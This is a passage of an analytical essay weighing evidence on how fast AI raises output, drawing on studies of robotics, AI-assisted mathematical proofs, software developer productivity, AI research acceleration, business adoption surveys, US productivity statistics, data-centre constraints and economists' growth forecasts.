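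The rate of improvement is more striking than the result. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from another Chinese outlet, 智东西, reports that success rates on other tasks rose from an earlier model's 0% to 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging cup, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that Apptronik's chief executive said a few weeks of extra training had brought large gains, and that performance fell only slightly on the real production line. Better software produced much of this progress, which supports McCluskey's view that physical tasks will follow mental ones, though not his date of 2030.

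Robots also need practice in the real world. Apptronik opened a site in Texas to collect training data from working robots (Abdullahi, 2026, *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’*). But unlike a human apprentice, a robot can pass on what it learns to every other robot running the same model, so even physical know-how could spread without experienced people having to move.

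Companies still have to build the robots, and politics affects the supply. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* notes that many robot bodies come from China and that the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots. Factories are also cautious. Autocar's *Mercedes-Benz begins using AI robotics to make its cars* described tests of Apptronik's robots at the company's Berlin factory in early 2025. Mercedes was still testing them more than a year and a half later, even though the software had become far better.

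## AI at work in mathematics, software and AI research

People can do mathematics, write software and study AI without recruiting patients or growing cells, and with little physical work beyond building and powering computers. On the knowledge-scarcity view, AI should therefore bring larger gains in these fields than in medicine or manufacturing.

### Famous problems in mathematics

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture Bernhard Riemann published in 1859, is about prime numbers such as 7 and 11, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Mathematicians have a formula for roughly how many primes lie below a given number, and the hypothesis implies a very tight limit on the formula's error. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the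 Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Within a day, independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs.

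On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem. This decades-old question asks whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller space inside it into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found a counterexample, a transformation that maps no such smaller space into itself.

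These results are about as close as real life comes to adding only intelligence, because the main change was more and better reasoning, along with the computing power to run it. Mathematicians needed no laboratory or permit to work on Riemann's conjecture, most of the relevant research was public, and a proof would have brought fame and a $1 million prize. Yet nobody found one in 167 years. Such famous successes are strong evidence that intelligence was scarce in mathematics, though they don't show how often AI fails on other problems.

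These results are not yet evidence about growth. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and software that finds large primes for encryption worked well without a proof. A new method could be worth more than the answer if mathematicians could use it elsewhere, but people may need years to understand the proof, even though checking it took a day. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

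Useful mathematics can also take a long time to affect the economy. Number theory had few commercial uses until the 1970s, when cryptographers built new kinds of encryption on it. The lack of any economic effect after two weeks is therefore not evidence against the knowledge-scarcity view. Ideas may have been scarce in mathematics even if a lack of mathematics was not what held back the economy.

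### Twice as many code changes

Software has customers, so it is easier to trace from idea to use. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers at the company. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

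AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared changes in output between developers who started using AI and coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. They cautiously estimate that AI raised output 1.46-fold. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, perhaps because of better models or AI reviewing, or for unrelated reasons.

Developers produced about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and the gain grew over the following months as they used it more. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing, but this may be because productive people found more uses for the tools. The gains from electric motors were also delayed, but by decades instead of months.

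Developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. In April 2026 the company spent $856 per developer on its main AI tool, which is little compared with an engineer's salary and comes to roughly $20 per pull request. But He and colleagues did not measure whether the extra code was worth anything to customers.

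### Where the gain was lost

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed software further towards its users. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The tools range from programs that complete a line of code to agents that finish a task alone. These are the estimated effects of using all of them:

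| Measure of output | Output with AI tools (without them = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The two studies agree fairly well that AI greatly increases the number of pull requests. Demirer and colleagues also measure finished releases, which He and colleagues do not, and find a gain of only 30%.

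Much of the fall from 17.3 to 2.8 may mean little, because lines of code are a poor measure of output and AI can easily write more of them than a task needs. The fall from 2.5 to 1.3 is more important, because it means each release now contains almost twice as many pull requests as before. Some releases may therefore be better, in which case the 30% rise in releases understates the gain.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to work that people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what one stage produces and the human effort at the next. If code and human effort each account for half the cost of a stage, unlimited free code would raise that stage's output by only 26%, by the earlier formula for infinite automation.

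Review is the clearest example of such a bottleneck. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. The company responded by letting AI do much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

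Giving the bottleneck task to a machine kept the work moving, much as critics of the weak-link models would expect. It may also have reduced quality in ways that take years to notice. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which is reassuring, but this measure does not capture code that works today and will be hard to modify later.

Fitting new code into an old program was another obstacle. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by 12% in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not be the whole explanation. Large companies in banking or insurance, which often depend on very old software, might gain less than this company did.

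The last obstacles are choosing what to build and finding people who want it. Since mid-2025 the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and slightly in Google's Play Store. Demirer and colleagues measured new apps' total use in their first three months by downloads or numbers of ratings. But total use did not rise in any of these stores or on SourceForge, an older download site, and a growing share of apps had almost no users.

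Either the additional apps are not very good or people have not discovered them yet, and the data don't show which. People also have limited time for apps. Someone who replaces a mediocre budgeting app with an excellent one is better off, but total downloads may hardly change. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where a program that saves an hour of work is valuable even if only ten people use it. App store data are therefore useful for detecting a shortage of demand, but they are a poor measure of software's total contribution to the economy.

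It is also unclear how much smarter models would help by themselves. Demirer and colleagues find that gains from AI tools follow the release of major new models. A separate study, by He and colleagues, finds that developers who used AI did not gain significantly more than those who didn't after any of three such releases. But very few developers worked without AI by then, so its estimates are imprecise. The study by Demirer and colleagues is larger and provides better evidence on this point. Better models seem to raise the output of code, but nobody has shown that they raise the use of software equally.

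### Is AI research getting faster?

AI companies use their own tools to build better AI, and they can test the results without waiting for customers. In 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, spent eleven weeks examining this work at Anthropic. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

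METR measured how fast Anthropic's models are improving, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4, so it is much clearer that improvement has sped up than by how much.

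According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. This estimate is based partly on interviews and internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. If it is right and progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI.

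Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

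In an interview published on 29 November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

These statements may all be true. Each company's figures come from its own models and its own index, so one company could be speeding up while another isn't. DeepMind asked whether its progress was faster than before, while Kavukcuoglu was talking about the causes of that progress. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI could be a major cause of progress just by keeping the index rising at its old rate. Kavukcuoglu also spoke after newer models had come out, and as an executive he has reasons to make his company's AI sound impressive.

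Neither index measures the whole of AI research. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, and a model's scores on them may improve twice as fast without its usefulness to a hospital improving at the same rate.

### Is computing power the weak link?

More computing power could also have sped up research at Anthropic. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train Anthropic's main models does not explain the acceleration. But companies use separate computing power for experiments, and that could have grown faster.

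Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. Tadepalli uses this formula:

speed of software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With research compute fixed, AI would have to increase effective labour 3.5-fold to double the speed of progress. If research compute also doubled, doubling effective labour would be enough. By this reasoning, AI's labour accounts for less than half of the acceleration at Anthropic, rather than 80%, and progress would have been more than 1.45 times as fast as before even without AI's help. The argument is plausible, though AI would still be indirectly responsible for some of the acceleration if the company bought the extra chips because AI had made them more useful.

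The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, which is too optimistic if experiments are a weak link.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates this elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but the results are inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu examined how computing per employee changed as researchers' wages rose relative to the price of computing. If companies respond by using much more computing per employee, computing and researchers are good substitutes.

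Their first estimate is 2.58, which means that a doubling of wages relative to the price of computing goes with about a sixfold rise in computing per employee. But companies were also buying more chips because larger models worked better, regardless of wages, so the estimate may be too high.

The second estimate assumes that researchers need experiments almost as large as the company's biggest models. Computation became cheaper over these years, but experiments of that size became more expensive because the models grew so quickly. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

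The second estimate is even less reliable than the first. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Training compute therefore explains most of the variation in their measure of research compute almost automatically, which leaves little for wages and prices to explain. They also had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The data can't show whether computing is a weak link.

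Newer work has clarified the question more than it has answered it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between the computing that companies use for experiments, for training their main models and for running AI systems that do research. If a company has a fixed number of chips, running more of these systems leaves fewer chips to test their ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI replaces human research labour but leaves out shortages of computing for experiments and training.

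METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. This is some evidence that computing power is not yet a severe constraint there, but it doesn't show what would happen if the company stopped adding chips.

### Choosing experiments well

A researcher who can't run more experiments may be able to choose better ones. Suppose one in ten experiments leads to an improvement. If a more intelligent researcher's better judgement raises the success rate to 23%, 100 experiments produce 23 improvements. Getting that many at the old rate would take 230 experiments, and so 2.3 times as much computing.

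*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this kind of judgement with eight tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data. An AI model or a human expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same AI agent wrote all the code, so differences in programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use one advanced chip for up to 40 hours.

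At least two of the 24 experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models they tested, used computing 2.3 times as efficiently. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score, a model with this advantage would need about 17. Claude also cost roughly a thirtieth as much as the experts.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the experts, but the size of its lead is uncertain. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Tadepalli's formula implies that a 2.3-fold gain in the efficiency of research compute would make software progress about 45% faster, if the tasks are representative of AI research as a whole.

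Better judgement can replace only some of the computing. In the earlier example, a perfect researcher would make every experiment succeed, so 100 experiments could do the work of at most 1,000 old ones. Some improvements work on small models but fail on large ones, and someone has to run the large experiment to find out. Jaffe and Sherburn designed their tasks to give quick feedback on a single chip, which probably makes good choices easier than in a project that uses thousands of chips for weeks.

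Jaffe and Sherburn found no similar acceleration in the models' final scores, which have doubled relative to the experts' about every 14.6 months since 2023. AI is therefore improving much faster at reaching a good result quickly than at finding an excellent one. The saving is still valuable to a company with too few chips, because it can use the spare hours to test another idea.

All eight tasks gave the researcher a problem to solve, but in real research someone must first decide which problem is worth the computing. Models appear to be worse at this. In TASTE, a test by Anthropic, models choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing.

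Results from social science are similar. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly do not choose better questions.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on specific approaches. This test is less convincing because a model with a better idea than anyone published would score poorly.

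If models remain poor at choosing problems, this could limit AI research even when computing is plentiful. Better AI might remove that limit, since the shortage would be of intelligence rather than equipment. Mathematicians have avoided much of this difficulty because they agreed long ago that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving.

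## AI use in firms, national productivity figures and forecasts

Outside of research, AI raises output only where people use it. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% at the start of November 2026. If it keeps rising by almost 8 percentage points a year, half of American businesses will be using AI by early 2030.

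Earlier figures are not comparable, because the Bureau used to ask only about AI "in producing goods or services", which left out uses such as marketing. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows reported use at the largest firms rising from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026. The new question probably explains most of that jump. In October 2026 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new name for it. The new name seems to have made little difference, since the share went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then to 25.0%.

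Other estimates are much higher. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that they cover different organisations and count different things as use. Ramp, a company that handles business spending, records whether its customers paid for an AI product. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) describes the result as more than half of all businesses, but Ramp's customers are not a random sample. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), from the consultancy McKinsey, draws on a survey of people in 97 countries, more than a third of whom work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. In a survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, AI use has almost tripled since September 2023.

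| Source | Coverage | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | American businesses with employees | November 2026 | 25% |
| Census Bureau | American businesses with 250 or more employees | July–October 2026 | 41% |
| Office for National Statistics | British businesses with 10 or more employees | June 2026 | 35% |
| Ramp | Its American business customers | September 2026 | 56% |
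| Yotzov and colleagues | American, British, German and Australian firms | Published February 2026 | 69% |
| McKinsey | Organisations in 97 countries | May–June 2026 | Almost 90% |

Company size explains part of the difference. In the main Census figure, a family plumbing firm and a national bank each count as one business. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weighted firms by number of employees, the American figure for the winter of 2025–26 rose from 18% to 32%.

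Businesses have become good at predicting their own AI use, with recent forecasts about right or slightly too low. In 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, TechInformed reports. In surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, between 20% and 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The actual share passed 23% in August.

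### Many users, few hours

Having used AI in the past two weeks can mean very little use. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, a survey of American adults, found that 40.5% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in August 2026. But they used it in only 5.3% of all working hours, and workers estimated that it saved time equal to 2.1% of all working hours. For a typical user with a 40-hour week, that is about five hours of use and two hours saved.

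According to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), the same survey found that about 41% of workers used AI in November 2025. So the share of workers using AI hardly changed in nine months, while the share of businesses using it grew by about a third. Perhaps employers were formally adopting tools that their staff already used.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call current use "widespread but shallow". People use AI in many occupations, but for most tasks, fewer than half of the workers who do them use it. The time savings are even more concentrated. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 American adults and found that 9% of workers save at least eight hours a week and account for more than half of all hours saved. Another 55% do not use AI regularly. If these reports are accurate, today's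 tools could save much more time than they do, though some jobs surely suit AI better than others.

AI companies can observe use directly instead of asking people about it. OpenAI's 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT* counted 700 million weekly users in July of that year, but over 70% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans were unrelated to work. Chat logs also provide little information about who is using AI for what. Bick and colleagues find that classifying chats tends to assign too many of them to generic activities, such as editing text, that occur in many occupations.

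Generative AI has nevertheless spread faster than earlier technologies. According to Harvard University's tracker, it reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time personal computers took. In 2024 the same economists estimated that about 40% of American adults used it two years after ChatGPT appeared, compared with 20% for the internet after two years and for personal computers after three.

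The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that this comparison ignores hours of use and cost. An office in 1984 had to spend thousands of dollars on a computer, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. This is a good objection, since AI spread quickly partly because computers and the internet were already in place. Historically, countries that adopted a technology soon after its invention did not always go on to use it heavily.

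### Pay and hours in Denmark

Danish researchers can link survey answers to official records of pay and hours. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations in which chatbots should be especially useful, including accountants, software developers, customer support staff and teachers. They compared changes in pay and hours between workers who had adopted chatbots and similar workers who had not.

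The average effects were close to zero, and the margins of error exclude effects larger than 2%. This was also true of people who used chatbots every day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not hire or dismiss more people than other workplaces.

Work changed more than pay. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 17% of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the AI wrote, compared with 8% elsewhere. About 40% of workers had tried chatbots for work where the employer did nothing to promote them, compared with 93% where the employer encouraged use, supplied a company chatbot and trained people. At employers that did all three, nearly a fifth of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. This fits the implementation view, although such employers may attract people who like new tools.

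The study is strong evidence against large early effects on pay, but weaker evidence about productivity. Humlum and Vestergaard had company accounts only up to 2022, so they could not measure output. In an earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, they reported average time savings of about 3%. If workers received a third of that as higher pay, their earnings would rise by 1%, which this method could easily miss. The records also end in December 2024, so even the 2026 update does not cover the much more capable AI agents that came later.

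National statistics can mislead about the effects of AI. Employment of young workers fell in the occupations most exposed to AI in both Denmark and the United States, and many people blamed AI for the American decline. But in Denmark, young workers did no worse at workplaces that had adopted chatbots than at those that had not.

### American productivity through the third quarter of 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Growth since the second quarter was much faster, at an annual rate of 4.9%, but quarterly figures jump around. These are the longer averages:

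| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |

Productivity growth has therefore recovered from a poor decade, but it is only about as fast as its long-run average.

AI is an unlikely explanation for the start of this recovery. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023, weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Late that year, just 3 to 5% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. AI may have added to growth since then.

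The figures also change after publication. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated productivity growth over the year to the third quarter at 2.1% (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), then revised it to 2.4% a few weeks later. That 0.3-point increase is more than half of what Cowen expects AI to add to annual growth. In an earlier revision, the bureau raised its productivity figures for 2024 and 2025 solely because people had worked fewer hours than it had thought.

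Even a reliable productivity figure would have several possible causes. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, reports that employers added only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter, and suggests that the surge in productivity could explain why. But slow hiring could also have raised productivity. A company that stops hiring beginners has a more experienced workforce, so its output per hour rises without any new technology. Building data centres also adds to American output, whether or not anyone later benefits from the AI they run.

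The lack of a boom doesn't show that AI is useless either. If workers turned all the time they say AI saves into extra output, productivity would now be about 2% higher than without AI. That averages almost 0.6 percentage points a year since ChatGPT's release, and the unrecorded investment behind the productivity J-curve could hide part of the gain.

A rough calculation shows how hard it is to detect an effect of this size. Suppose productivity growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points for reasons unrelated to AI. The margin of error for average growth over n years is then about

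2 × 1.5 / √n percentage points.

An effect of half a point would take 36 years to stand out from this variation, while an effect of 3 points would stand out after one year. National statistics are therefore good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the American economy, but they vary too much to show whether it has had an effect of half a point or none at all.

### What holds firms back

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. More than two thirds used AI regularly themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. British businesses that have adopted AI use only 1.6 kinds of AI tool on average, according to The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026).

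Firms mostly cite ordinary obstacles to using AI. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reports on a survey in which 1,320 small British firms cited cost, skills and trust. Only 6% had made AI part of daily work across the business. Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026) summarises a 2025 government survey in which 80% of British businesses neither used AI nor planned to, and 51% considered it irrelevant to their business.

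A roofer who calls AI irrelevant may be right, since it can't yet carry tiles onto a roof, but he may also not know that it could write his quotes and chase unpaid bills. The high-growth start-ups also found more uses for AI once they learned how other firms had reorganised around it. So a firm may refuse to adopt AI because it lacks knowledge, even if that knowledge is about implementation.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to spread even if it improves quickly. They distinguish four steps: researchers invent better methods, developers build products with them, people start using the products, and organisations change to make good use of them. Each step has its own speed limit, and better models directly speed up only the early steps.

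Their clearest examples come from work where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used American program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already knew. Hospitals have good reason to test such tools slowly. The case is less relevant to writing advertisements or software, where people can spot many errors immediately and correct them easily.

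### Can AI install itself?

The main reply is that AI, unlike an electric motor, can help with its own adoption. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a "drop-in remote worker" that would join a company much as a new employee does, reading its documents and exchanging messages with colleagues. Firms would not have to redesign their work around it. He expects that adapting weaker systems will take so long that many firms will skip them, and he thinks the economic effect could then arrive quite suddenly.

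There is some evidence that AI can make implementation easier. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying some software because AI coding tools let them build it themselves, without waiting for a supplier. At large organisations, the share of respondents who reported extending AI agents beyond trials rose from 27% to 40% in a year, but at smaller organisations it stayed at 22%. If AI already made its own installation easy, small firms without technical staff should have gained the most.

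An AI employee also needs access to the company's systems, and somebody has to be responsible for its mistakes. It can explain to a bank how to replace a 40-year-old database, but managers still have to accept the risk. The Pakistani football makers show that even a simple and profitable method can fail if the people who must use it lose money by doing so.

New firms can avoid some of these difficulties because they have no old systems or job descriptions to protect. Yotzov and colleagues find that younger firms use AI more. In the Census data, businesses with one to four employees use AI slightly more than those with five to nineteen, so adoption does not always increase with size.

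How quickly new firms could change the economy depends on how fast they grow. Suppose that each year new firms built around AI replace firms producing another 2% of national output, and that they are 50% more productive than the firms they replace. After ten years they would have replaced firms that produced a fifth of output, and national productivity would be about 10% higher, a gain of roughly one percentage point a year. That would be a large gain, but the number of firms Americans start each year has been falling relative to the number of existing firms for decades. In banking, medicine and electricity, a new firm also needs a licence before it can compete.

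### Data centres

AI companies themselves face limits on implementation. They have plenty of money and know how to build data centres, but they need electricity, equipment and permission. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI responsible for about three quarters of the increase. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, the agency expects slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging to restrain growth. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data centres than the grids can currently supply.

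These limits still leave room for rapid growth. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the projection implies that this will grow by almost 16% a year. More efficient chips and software also let companies do more with the same power. Roodman and Bye's 13-fold annual fall in the cost of a given benchmark score is far larger than any plausible increase in electricity supply. Grid delays are therefore more likely to slow the training and use of the largest new models than to make today's level of AI scarce.

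Voters are another obstacle to data centres. On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures about them, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* reports that the industry lost almost all of these votes. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

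Like the residents of Fukuyama's city, these voters would bear the burdens of a project that largely benefits others. Developers might win some of them over by paying for new power lines or sharing revenue with the town, and AI could help design such a deal. But a town that does not want the building can still refuse. So far, the votes clearly limit where companies can build, but their effect on how much companies can build is less clear, because a developer that loses in one town can try another. The effect on total supply would be much greater if states adopted similar rules.

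### Forecasts and their assumptions

In 2024 economists' forecasts for the next decade already differed about tenfold, even when they used the same formula. Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimated

gain in TFP = share of work AI could help with × share of that work where using it pays × average cost saving.

He took values of about 20%, 23% and 14.4% from other studies, which give a gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?*, put more optimistic values into the same framework and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year. They got 0.8 to 1.3 points when they instead compared AI with electricity and computers.

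Small disagreements about each factor can produce a tenfold difference in the result, for example if the first factor is tripled, the second doubled and the third raised by two thirds. Acemoglu's estimate also leaves out any speedup in scientific discovery, which is the main effect expected under the knowledge-scarcity view.

Acemoglu's figure now looks too low. If AI saves 2.1% of working hours and labour receives 52.7% of output, as in the latest productivity release, AI has already cut costs by about 1.1%, well above the gain he estimated for the whole decade. This calculation relies on workers' own estimates and assumes they use the saved time productively, which the executives' answers give some reason to doubt. But AI is also now much more capable than the systems in the studies he used.

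The executives expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, or slightly less than half a percentage point a year. They expect it to reduce employment by 0.7%, while employees expect an increase of 0.5%. Businesses have recently predicted their own use of AI successfully, which is a modest reason to take the productivity forecast seriously, but AI's effects are harder to predict than its use.

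Past US growth also supports modest forecasts. Conversable Economist quotes Charles Jones's observation that electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers apparently never changed America's long-run growth rate of about 2% a year. Perhaps the country needed all of them just to keep growing at that rate. However, none of these technologies could do most of the work of a scientist or manager, so this record is weak evidence about how AI that can do that work would affect growth.

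### Capability or its effect on growth?

Forecasters can reach different numbers because they expect different things of AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. A simple formula separates the two:

expected growth = p × G + (1 − p) × 2%

Here p is the probability that AI can do nearly all jobs by some date, and G is the growth rate if it can. If two people agree that G is 5%, but one puts p at 20% and the other at 60%, their forecasts are 2.6% and 3.8%. If they instead agree that p is 40%, but one puts G at 3% and the other at 20%, their forecasts are 2.4% and 9.2%.

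Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about how much economic growth capable AI would produce. Cowen and Amodei, for example, both expect very capable AI, but Amodei forecasts a growth rate at least four times as high as Cowen's. Knowing exactly what next year's models can do would not settle their disagreement, which depends on how much the remaining bottlenecks would limit growth.

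In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he had thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

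Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published two weeks later, he gave a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. But he has also argued that full automation could make growth explosive. His expected growth could therefore be close to Cowen's for 2030 but many times higher for 2050.

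Patel and Erdil are predicting slightly different things, since full automation includes physical work and matching the best experts may not. AI's progress in mathematics is good evidence of how soon it will match experts at mental work, but little evidence of how soon machines will be able to rewire a house, or whether a town will let a company build a factory to make those machines.
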